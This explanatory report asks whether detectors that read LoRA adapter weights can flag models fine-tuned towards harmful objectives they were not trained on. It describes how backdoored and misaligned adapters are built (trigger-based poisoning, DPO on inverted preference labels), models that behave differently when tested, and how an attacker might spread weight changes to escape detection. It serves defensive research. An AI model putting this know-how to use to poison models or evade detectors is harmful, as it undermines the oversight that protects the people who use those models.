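# Whether a detector trained on one fine-tuning objective can flag models altered by another

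## Fine-tuning, weight changes and the question of transfer

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might use it to make a general-purpose model better at answering questions about its own products. It can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or add a behaviour that the next user neither wants nor suspects. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns input text into output text. Several research groups have built classifiers, or detectors, that take these weights, or quantities computed from them, and score how suspicious the fine-tuning looks without running the model. A detector learns from examples of models with harmful alterations and models with harmless ones. Its developers choose the harmful examples, which may differ from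 the alterations an attacker makes.

### The weight change and the adapter

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing several large matrices of weights. If one such matrix is W₀ before fine-tuning, it is W₀ + ΔW afterwards. A detector examines the weight change ΔW, since subtracting the original matrix leaves only the contribution of the fine-tuning. This requires knowing which base model was fine-tuned.

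Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix, so ΔW has as many entries as W₀. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a seven-billion-weight Llama model as its example. In that model, a single matrix in the attention mechanism (the part of a layer that passes information between positions in the text) has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a much smaller substitute called low-rank adaptation, which leaves W₀ untouched during training and restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For the Llama matrix and a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 of the original count. The rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the change can act, and in ordinary LoRA whoever does the training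 picks it in advance.

A LoRA adapter is the file that holds the A and B matrices. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of attention matrix. A user loads the adapter on top of the base model, and each adapted matrix then computes W₀x + BAx for an input x. This format is convenient for detection because a detector can compute ΔW = BA from the adapter alone. However, the format doesn't reveal the adapter's purpose. An adapter for polite customer service and one for helping with crimes can have the same shape, size and file layout, and differ only in their values. Detectors usually condense those values into a few summary numbers per matrix, called spectral features, before classifying the adapter.

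### Objectives and methods

Fine-tuning involves two separate choices, the training objective and the training method. The objective is what fine-tuning pushes the model towards, and the data and the reward or preference labels determine it. The method is the procedure that produces the new weights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with target answers. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the target answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model learns to imitate the answers, whether they are good or bad.

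Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the invention of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses two answers to each prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a dispreferred one y⁻. Training minimises the loss

−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model (normally the one it started from), σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the new model may drift from the reference. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, with the hardest push on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Nothing in the formula requires the preferred answer to be the decent one. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective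 and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made harmful adapters by taking a public set of human preference judgements from the AI company Anthropic and swapping the labels.

A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) add a multiple of such a vector to the activations at one layer to strengthen or weaken a behaviour without changing any weights. Paul converted steering into a weight change with a procedure that computes the difference between a layer's activations on contrasting inputs, decomposes it, and writes the result into the A and B matrices at a chosen strength. This procedure involves no step-by-step training, so it produces ΔW quite differently from SFT or DPO.

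### Backdoors and emergent misalignment

A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an early detector for adapters, writes it as a function that returns the model's normal output without the trigger and the attacker's output with it. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) give the example of an adapter that prints "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" occurs. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of the training data. The attacker wants the adapter to still do its advertised task well, because otherwise nobody would download it.

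Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, without any trigger. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code. Wang and colleagues then produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other fields. One of their models, trained on the car-maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to get money. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

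This makes "objective" hard to define. The data trained that model to give bad advice about cars, but the model also developed broader harmful behaviour that the data didn't call for. Whoever uploads such a model may not know that anything is wrong with it, and a collection of known attacks may contain nothing that resembles its training data.

### Why inspect weights without running the model

Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for anyone to download, listed 3,192,960 of them on its *Models* page in late October 2026. Adapters have multiplied there too. Sun and colleagues put their number at just over 10,000 in January 2024, and *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) put it in the hundreds of thousands. Backdooring an adapter takes a consumer graphics card and little training, so it is easy to add a bad one.

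A repository's documentation offers limited protection. Uploaders can falsify it and can strip or edit the metadata, according to the Help Net Security news report *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. Auditing the training data would help, but repositories rarely have it, so the remaining options are to run the model or inspect its weights.

Testing a model by running it means sending prompts and judging the answers, which Paul calls expensive, slow and gameable. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues raise the stronger objection that the defender does not know the trigger. If the trigger is "cf", a tester who never types it will see a well-behaved model however many prompts they try. They also cite evidence that open-weight models can behave differently when a situation looks like an evaluation, and that this tendency increases with model size. They infer that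 a malicious adapter might not show its malicious behaviour during a test. Reading the weight change ΔW avoids these problems because it requires neither a trigger nor a prompt.

The argument for inspecting weights is much stronger for backdoors than for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues measure emergent misalignment with 44 prompts, one of which asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a misaligned model's answers to such questions often reveal the problem. Behavioural testing therefore works for alterations of this kind, although inspecting weights takes less computing time across a large repository. Behavioural testing also yields better evidence when it finds something, because a harmful answer is a direct observation of harm, while a high detector score shows only that the model resembles earlier harmful ones. With millions of models to screen, even a low false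 positive rate would flag many harmless uploads.

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

Suppose that a detector gives the following scores to nine models. The numbers are invented.

| Model | True status | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| A | altered | 0.92 |
| B | altered | 0.81 |
| C | benign | 0.70 |
| D | altered | 0.64 |
| E | benign | 0.40 |
| F | altered | 0.35 |
| G | benign | 0.22 |
| H | benign | 0.15 |
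| I | benign | 0.08 |

To act on the scores, a user needs a threshold above which the detector flags a model. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags A, B, C and D. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of altered models flagged, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign models flagged, here one of five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds F, which is altered, and E, which is benign, so the rates rise to 100% and 40%. Raising it to 0.75 reduces the detection rate to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0%.

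AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The curve plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves, so AUC doesn't depend on choosing any one threshold. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one altered and one benign model. A and B each outscore all five benign models, D outscores four and F outscores three, which makes 17 pairs out of 20 and an AUC of 0.85. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. A value well below 0.5 is an inversion, which is worse than guessing because the altered models tend to score as safer than the benign ones.

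A good AUC does not guarantee a usable threshold. If every score in the table were halved, the order would stay the same and the AUC would still be 0.85, but the highest score would be 0.46 and a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. This can easily happen when a detector is applied to unfamiliar models, because its threshold was set on familiar ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set theirs on a reserved part of the training collection. If the benign and poisoned scores there do not overlap, they put the threshold a quarter of the way up the gap between the highest benign score and the lowest poisoned one. If the scores overlap, they put it where the detection rate minus the false-positive rate is largest. In the invented table, this second rule would put the threshold just under 0.35 and wrongly flag two in five benign models. To report accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues instead flag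 exactly as many adapters as the test set has backdoored ones. This isolates the quality of the ranking, as they intend, but someone screening a repository would not know how many adapters are backdoored.

### The question, and four ways for a new model to differ

A detector trained on models altered towards one harmful objective, along with benign models, can be tested on models altered towards another harmful objective with the same base model, training method and adapter type. The test is whether the detector scores these models above benign models that had the same kind and amount of fine-tuning, and whether the threshold from the original training still catches them at a tolerable false-positive rate.

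Transfer is a detector's performance on a kind of alteration absent from its training set. This report covers only transfer across fine-tuning objectives, but a model from a public repository may well also differ from the training set in its fine-tuning method, adapter type and base model.

With care, an experimenter can change the objective alone. Paul trained one group of adapters with DPO on inverted judgements of harmlessness and another on inverted judgements of helpfulness, using the same learning rate, β and number of examples. Objectives can differ a little or a lot. Two backdoors with different triggers but the same harmful output are closer to each other than either is to a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests. A detector trained on one backdoor may flag the other and still miss the model that no longer refuses.

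Someone can reach a similar result with a different training method, for instance by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong medical advice instead of supplying it as target answers. Wang and colleagues used both methods, though on different base models.

Adapter types differ in ways that bear directly on what a detector has to work with. Sun and colleagues describe four variants of LoRA:

- QLoRA stores the base model at 4-bit precision during training.
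- LoRA+ gives B a much higher learning rate than A.
- AdaLoRA adjusts the rank as training proceeds.
- DoRA splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction, applies BA to the direction and then rescales, so that BA is no longer the whole of ΔW.

*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* collected 958 user-made LoRA adapters for a single Llama model, after discarding most other adapter types, and found that even these varied widely in rank and in the layers they modify. Some fine-tuning uses no adapter at all, and *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data.

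A different base model may have weight matrices with different dimensions, and even where the dimensions match, a given row or column may not play the same role. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues train a separate detector for each of their three base models.

A detector's failure on one of these four counts is not evidence about another. If a detector trained on Llama adapters does badly on adapters for Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, the cause may be that weight changes typically differ in size between the two families. That would not show whether two harmful objectives leave similar traces within one family. Likewise, success on five adapter types is not evidence that a detector will recognize a new kind of harm.

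Published tests often change two things at once, so it is hard to tell which one produced the result. In Paul's collection, all the benign baselines come from SFT, while the harmful adapters come from DPO or steering. A detector that separates the groups may be detecting harm or just DPO. One of the held-out tests has a similar problem. It applies a detector trained on DPO adapters to adapters steered towards sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Paul labels this the same objective under a different method, but the DPO adapters were trained for inverted harmlessness and inverted helpfulness, so the objective changed too. To separate the effects of objective and method, an experimenter would have to train every objective with every method and add a benign control for each method. Even two harmful objectives and two methods would require six groups of adapters, each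 large enough to split into training and test sets.

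## How a detector reads an adapter's weights

A detector loads an adapter's A and B matrices, computes a few properties of each product ΔW = BA, puts them on a common scale and combines them into one suspicion score. The choice of properties matters because two adapters with the same values for all of them get the same score, even if they make a model behave differently.

### From matrices to singular values

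The simplest input for a classifier would be the numbers in the adapter file. These are hard to compare between adapters because many different pairs of A and B have the same product. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A changes the stored numbers but leaves BA, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim et al., 2024) gives the general rule that, for any invertible r × r matrix M, BM and M⁻¹A have the same product as B and A. A classifier that reads A and B directly can therefore pick up differences that have no effect on the model.

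Multiplying out BA removes the ambiguity but produces millions of numbers per matrix. PEFTGuard, the detector of Sun and colleagues, feeds such raw products to a neural network. Spectral detectors condense each product first, using the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each v is a direction in the matrix's input and each u is a direction in its output. All the vectors have length 1, the v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ are the strengths of the pieces. For an input x, the first piece measures how far x points along v₁, multiplies the result by σ₁ and adds that much of u₁ to the output. The other pieces work the same way.

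A rank-8 adapter has at most eight nonzero singular values per matrix, so eight strengths and eight pairs of directions fully describe the change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The list of strengths is the spectrum of ΔW, hence the name "spectral features". The spectrum depends only on the product BA, so every pair of A and B with the same product has the same spectrum.

### Size, shape and direction

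Paul sorts the features into three families. The size features grow with the overall strength of the weight change:

- The Frobenius norm is ‖ΔW‖ = √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), which equals the square root of the sum of all squared entries.
- The largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest factor by which ΔW can stretch any input.

The size of an adapter's weights is an ambiguous clue, since longer training usually moves the weights further whatever the data contain. In a pilot study by Paul, the norms rose with every increase in the number of training steps. A detector that relies on size may therefore flag a benign adapter because someone trained it for a long time.

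The shape features describe how the strength is spread over the directions. Multiplying ΔW by ten does not change them. Let pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) be the i-th singular value's share of the total.

- Stable rank is ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁².
- Entropy is H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ), where a zero share contributes nothing.
- Effective rank is e^H, which turns the entropy into a rough count of directions.
- Concentration is p₁, the share of the largest singular value.

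If an adapter matrix has eight singular values, all equal to 1, each share is 1/8, so the concentration is 0.125, the entropy is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 and the effective rank is 8. The stable rank is 8/1 = 8. If one singular value is 9 and the others are zero, the entropy is 0 and the concentration, effective rank and stable rank are all 1. Real adapters lie between these extremes, as in the middle column.

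| Feature | Eight values of 1 | One 9 and seven 1s | One 9 and seven 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 2.83 | 9.38 | 9 |
| Largest singular value | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Stable rank | 8 | 1.09 | 1 |
| Entropy | 2.08 | 1.54 | 0 |
| Effective rank | 8 | 4.65 | 1 |
| Concentration | 0.125 | 0.56 | 1 |

In the middle column, the stable rank suggests that the change has about one direction, while the effective rank suggests between four and five. The stable rank squares the singular values, so the seven small ones barely affect it. The word "concentration" also has two meanings in this literature. Pitzalis and colleagues use the largest singular value's share of the sum, which is 0.56 here. Paul uses its share of the variance, σ₁² / ‖ΔW‖², which is 0.92 and is the reciprocal of the stable rank.

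The shape features also depend on the rank chosen for the adapter. The highest possible entropy at rank r is ln r, which is 2.08 for rank 8 and 2.77 for rank 16. A detector trained only on rank-16 adapters could therefore mistake an ordinary rank-8 adapter for an unusually concentrated one.

Two weight changes can have identical spectra and still act on quite different inputs, so size and shape leave out much of what fine-tuning did. Direction features recover part of it. Paul averages the benign training adapters, takes the singular vectors ū₁, ū₂, … of the result, and compares them with those of the adapter under inspection:

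cos(uᵢ, ūᵢ) = uᵢ · ūᵢ.

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Paul added these features after the pilot showed that a detector could not identify the training objective from size.

Comparing singular vectors by cosine has weaknesses. Reversing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves their product unchanged, so the sign of the cosine can depend on an arbitrary choice in the software. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny difference in training can swap their order, making the comparison pair the wrong vectors.

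A detector that reads only singular values also cannot tell a weight change ΔW from its negative, −ΔW. Putterman and colleagues observe that negating one of the two thin matrices leaves every singular value unchanged, although it can ruin the fine-tuned model. If ΔW made a model refuse less and −ΔW made it refuse more, the detector would get the same input for both. Adding the u vectors would not solve this, since the minus sign can go with the v vectors instead. A detector has to look at how each u vector is paired with its v vector.

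### Getting the singular values cheaply

Decomposing the full product BA takes time, and a repository scan would have to do it for many matrices in every adapter. The low rank of ΔW allows a shortcut, which Pitzalis and colleagues derive using another standard tool, the QR decomposition. This splits a tall, thin matrix into a matrix Q of the same shape, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a small square matrix R. Applied to B and to the transpose of A, it gives

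B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, so ΔW = BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ.

Q₁ and Q₂ change the orientation of vectors without stretching them. Only the small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ stretches them, so it has the same nonzero singular values as ΔW. At rank 8 this matrix is 8 × 8, so the computer decomposes 64 numbers instead of 16,777,216. Multiplying the small matrix's left singular vectors by Q₁ then gives those of ΔW with little extra computation.

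Putterman and colleagues report that finding the singular values in this low-rank setting takes on the order of (m + n)r² operations for a matrix with m rows and n columns. Multiplying out BA alone takes on the order of mnr operations. For the rank-8 example, these are about 524,000 and 134 million operations, a 256-fold difference, ignoring constant factors.

### One detector from file to score

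The previous section described the threshold rule of the backdoor detector in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026). The first version of that detector reduced each adapter to five numbers. It added together the weight changes of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) at layer 21 of the model, then computed the sum's largest singular value, Frobenius norm, concentration, entropy and kurtosis. Kurtosis is high when a few entries of the matrix are far more extreme than the rest.

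The reasoning behind this choice is specific to backdoors. A backdoor links a trigger to a response, and the researchers expected this simple link to dominate the weight change. That would produce a large first singular value, high concentration and low entropy. A model that has learned to give bad advice on many subjects has not learned one simple link, so the reasoning doesn't obviously apply to it.

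The five numbers have different units and ranges, so the detector converts each to a z-score by subtracting the mean for benign adapters and dividing by their standard deviation. In an illustration from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, an adapter has a kurtosis of 5.4 against a benign mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, for a z-score of 2.75. The detector then maps each z-score to a value between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted sum. Kurtosis has a weight of 0.452 and concentration 0.353, so these two determine the result in most cases. The adapter in the illustration has a final score of 0.88, above the threshold of 0.718.

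The illustration shows the arithmetic, but its numbers cannot come from a real matrix. It lists a Frobenius norm of 12.3, but the norm could be at most about 8.5 if the largest singular value is 8.5 and makes up 92% of the total. On actual adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, this version of the detector classified 97 of 100 correctly, with one false alarm and two misses.

The current version keeps the four attention matrices apart and computes the five statistics for each, so that an adapter becomes a list of 20 numbers. Logistic regression turns the list into a score:

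score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀z₂₀ + b)).

The z's are the standardised features. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that poisoned adapters in the calibration set score close to 1 and benign ones close to 0. The suspicion score rises as features with positive weights grow and falls as those with negative weights grow.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated this version on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. They did this for each of three base models, a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma (from Google's family of open models). The detector classified every test adapter correctly.

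This is strong evidence that the method recognises new copies of attacks it has seen, but little evidence that it would catch unfamiliar ones, because the poisoned test adapters use the same two triggers as the calibration adapters. The benign test adapters were also familiar, at least in the first version, where they came from four of the eight datasets used for the benign calibration adapters. The test is also small for a tool meant to screen whole repositories. With no false alarms among 50 benign adapters, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. Pitzalis and colleagues, whose own detector computes spectral features separately for each attention head, later retested the five-number version on attacks outside its training set.

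Another experiment by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggests that the weights partly reflect the particular attack. They took the main singular direction of the attention output matrix in the Llama adapters, converted it into a ranking of tokens, and looked for a token from the "HACK" family among the top 20, assigning a rank of 21 if there was none. The average rank was 21 for benign adapters, 20.35 when 1% of the training data were poisoned, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. At the higher poisoning rates, the main direction of the weight change therefore partly corresponds to the attacker's chosen output. A backdoor with a different output would presumably have a different main direction.

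### Why each base model needs its own detector

An analysis of 2,104 adapters by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues shows why they calibrate the detector separately for each base model. They described each adapter by the five statistics, averaged over all its matrices, and measured the cosine similarity between adapters. The average similarity was 0.322 for pairs on the same base model and −0.154 for pairs on different base models. Poisoning shifted adapters in a consistent way within each family, but the poisoned adapters from the three families did not cluster together. Anyone who wants to screen adapters for a new base model must first collect or make labelled benign and poisoned examples for it.

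The most useful single feature also differed between the three models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found the same with a simpler detector and a different backdoor. Its adapters classify prompts as harmless or as attempted attacks, and the backdoor makes them classify any attack as harmless if it starts with a phrase citing an internet standard. Lelle tested many features one at a time. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the best feature was the standard deviation of the Frobenius norm across an adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted for their dimensions, with an AUC of 1.00. On a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the same feature's AUC fell to about 0.65, and no other feature of the kind exceeded 0.70. On a small Llama model, its AUC fell to 0.56, while the average norm had an AUC of 1.00.

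The samples are small, with only four clean adapters for each Qwen model and six adapters in total for Llama, so an AUC of 1.00 is weaker evidence than it seems. Detection failed on the larger Qwen model because the benign adapters varied so much that they hid the backdoor's effect. The random seed, which set each adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples, affected the norms more than the number of poisoned examples did.

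Lelle also found evidence against the idea that backdoors generally produce a concentrated spectrum. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, the concentration features had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, close to chance. Entropy averaged over the matrices outside the attention mechanism reached 0.92, but the norms did best. Poisoning had made the weight change slightly larger in many matrices without concentrating it in one direction. A detector that puts over a third of its weight on concentration, as the five-number version does, might do poorly on this backdoor.

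The right threshold depended on the adapter's rank. The best features kept their perfect AUC when Lelle trained adapters of rank 8 and rank 32, but the threshold from rank 16 caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every benign one at rank 32. Someone screening adapters can correct for this because an adapter's configuration file lists its rank.

Calibration also has to fix which layer the detector reads. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained adapters at several depths and combined four measures of how well benign and poisoned ones separate into a score between 0 and 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Rank mattered much less: going from rank 8 to rank 32 at layer 21 raised the score from 0.61 to 0.75. Reading only one layer saves time but misses changes in the others. The researchers also assume the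 attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who did could try to spread the change over more matrices or singular directions, though this might weaken the backdoor.

### Earlier detectors that read weights

Classifying models by their weights predates adapter detection. For *MLDS* (Clemens, 2021), volunteers' home computers trained tens of thousands of tiny networks, each to imitate one of five simple machines. Half of the networks had a backdoor that inverted the next three outputs after a secret sequence of three commands. Clemens gave standard classifiers all 4,364 weights of each network as a single list. For three of the machines, the best classifier told clean networks from backdoored ones with 99% to 100% accuracy. The best accuracy was 71% for the fourth machine and no more than 55% for the fifth, where guessing would give 50%. The backdoor and the network design were the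 same throughout, so even the legitimate task can determine whether a backdoor is detectable from the weights.

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked for a specific trace of a backdoor (or "trojan") in the weights instead of training a classifier. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. To make the model classify every image with the trigger as, say, a stop sign, an attacker adds the trigger to images of all classes and labels them "stop sign". Training then adds features from every class to the stop-sign row, which raises its average weight above that of the other rows. The method measures the gap between the highest and second-highest row averages, relative to the full range. For triggers in the form of a coloured polygon, one threshold missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the benign ones.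 Photo filters that altered the whole image were harder to detect. At a false-positive rate of 9%, the method missed 16% of the backdoored models according to the paper's table of results, although its text gives 2%.

This trace did not appear in language models that analyse computer code. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, examined nine models that did tasks such as spotting insecure code and that they or others had backdoored. They saw no shift in the weights of the target class, even when only the last layer had been trained. They suspect that larger models spread the change over more weights and that triggers in code, such as a line that does nothing, need smaller changes.

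Much of this research came out of TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity started in 2019. In its competitions, participants received models labelled clean or backdoored, built a detector, and submitted it for testing on hidden models. One team's detector used norms, stable rank, singular values and spectral entropy, much like the later adapter detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that this detector's AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds, including one on language models, but 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 on the last of three malware rounds. It also reports that weight analysis works less well on larger models, because they can hold a backdoor in many small changes. Lelle's results for the two Qwen models fit this pattern, though one model of each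 size is weak evidence for a trend.

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, another TrojAI team (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) dropped the summary statistics and treated every weight as a possible feature. They had found that average Frobenius norms were useless for separating clean and backdoored models in one image round. Their method subtracts the weights of the common starting model, leaving ΔW, and rescales each block of weights. It then keeps the 1,000 weights that individually best separate the two groups and fits a logistic regression to them. The method generally took about 50 training models to work well. In five of the six rounds on the public leaderboard, its AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00.

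In the sixth round the AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance. The organisers had given the test models different triggers and a different overall distribution from the training models. But Huster and colleagues found a case where a new trigger did little harm to detection. They trained small image classifiers with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger, fitted the detector to one kind, and tested it on the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 when they sorted the weights by value, to cancel out the arbitrary order of units in networks trained from scratch, and between 0.45 and 0.63 when they didn't. Both triggers served to make a classifier give a wrong label, so the result is about new triggers more than new objectives. Huster and colleagues warn that their method depends on having enough representative training models, and they left to future work a thorough study of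 which differences between training and test models it can tolerate.

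## When a rule learned on one objective works on another

Huster and colleagues fitted a detector to one kind of backdoor trigger and found that it could recognise another. A simple statistical model shows when to expect such a result for a new training objective. It makes the idealised assumptions that adapters follow bell curves of equal width and that the detector has learned the best possible rule. Under these assumptions, it gives a formula for the AUC on an objective the detector was not trained on.

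### Three clouds of adapters

Each adapter can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Suppose that the benign adapters form a Gaussian cloud around an average point. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies among benign adapters and which features vary together. Fine-tuning towards a harmful objective A produces a cloud of the same shape with its centre shifted by δA, a vector with one number per feature. Objective B shifts the centre by δB instead. The detector learns from benign adapters and adapters fine-tuned towards A, then has to score adapters fine-tuned towards B.

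For a linear detector, such as a logistic regression, the best coefficients for recognising A are

w = Σ⁻¹δA.

Zhang (2026), in *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*, traces this rule to the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1936 work. The rule favours features that A shifts far relative to their ordinary variation, and corrects for correlated features. Meisner, Carone and colleagues (2019) explain in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* that for Gaussian distributions with equal covariances, no other rule, linear or curved, is better at ranking A against benign adapters.

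Two numbers determine how this rule ranks B. One is B's distance from the benign centre in standard deviations, d = √(δBᵀΣ⁻¹δB). The other is the covariance-adjusted angle θ between the two shifts, given by

cos θ = δAᵀΣ⁻¹δB / (dA · d),

where dA is A's distance from the benign centre. The cosine is 1 if A and B shift adapters in the same direction and negative if their shifts partly oppose each other.

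On average, B adapters score higher than benign ones by wᵀδB, which equals dA · d · cos θ. Within each cloud, the scores have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw) = dA. The gap is therefore d · cos θ standard deviations. AUC compares one random adapter from each cloud, and the difference between two independent scores varies √2 times as much as a single score. This gives

AUC = Φ(d · cos θ / √2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove both ingredients: the AUC formula for any linear rule, and the fact that the cosine equals the gap a rule achieves divided by the largest gap possible.

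If B lies 4 standard deviations from the benign centre, the AUC is 0.998 at a cosine of 1, 0.80 at 0.3, 0.5 at 0 and 0.08 at −0.5. Full transfer, partial transfer, chance and inversion here differ only in the angle. Paul measured an inversion, with an AUC of 0, when the training method changed. The AUC also depends on B's distance. At a cosine of 0.3, it rises from 0.66 when B is 2 standard deviations away to 0.98 when B is 10 away. The formula doesn't include A's distance, so a detector that separates A more cleanly doesn't necessarily rank B any better.

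Adjusting for covariance can move the predicted AUC from chance to well below it. Suppose that a detector uses only the norm and the entropy of the weight change, each in units of its benign standard deviation, and that the two have a correlation of 0.5 among benign adapters. Objective A raises only the norm and objective B raises only the entropy, so the plain angle between the shifts is 90 degrees, which would mean chance performance if the two features were uncorrelated. Because benign adapters with high entropy tend to have a high norm, Fisher's rule for A adds the norm and subtracts half the entropy, which gives B adapters lower scores than benign ones. The adjusted cosine is −0.5, and if B raises the entropy by about 3.5 standard deviations, d is 4 and the AUC is 0.08.

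### Ranking and flagging

To flag a share α of benign adapters, a detector's user sets the threshold z standard deviations above the average benign score, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The detection rate on B is then

Φ(d · cos θ − z).

For a false-positive rate of 1%, z is 2.33. The table gives the results for d = 4. In the last column, the threshold is instead halfway between the average scores of benign adapters and A adapters. For that column, A is also at distance 4, and the test has equal numbers of benign and B adapters.

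| Cosine | AUC on B | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Accuracy with the halfway threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 95% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 53% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 13% | 59% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 0.08 | under 0.001% | 49% |

At a cosine of 0.3, the detector has an AUC of 0.80 but misses 87% of B adapters at a false-positive rate of 1%. Catching 80% of them would mean flagging 36% of benign adapters. Meisner and colleagues note that medical screening needs a very low false-positive rate, and the same is true of repository scans.

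Another weakness of the halfway threshold is that it rises with the strength of the training attack. If A alone moved from 4 to 10 standard deviations from the benign centre, the threshold would be at 5. A detector with a cosine of 0.6 would still have an AUC of 0.96 on B, but it would flag fewer than 1% of B adapters, and its accuracy would be 50%. Tests on unfamiliar attacks have produced this combination of high AUC and accuracy near 50%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set the threshold a quarter of the way up the gap between benign and poisoned scores, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

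A user can partly fix this failure without any examples of B by setting the threshold from benign scores alone. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same detector would then catch 53% of B adapters. An unfavourable angle is harder to fix. Reversing the scores would raise an AUC of 0.08 to 0.92, but the user would need labelled B adapters to know that the scores needed reversing.

### Evidence from classifiers that read activations

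The best evidence that the angle predicts transfer comes from linear probes, linear classifiers that use a model's activations instead of its weights. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-weight Llama model to separate true from false statements. They used five kinds of truth, such as empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds, and several kinds of lying. Every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on. The probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another but fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lying. Another probe was trained on examples in which the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. It had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, which means it tended to rank true and false statements in reverse.

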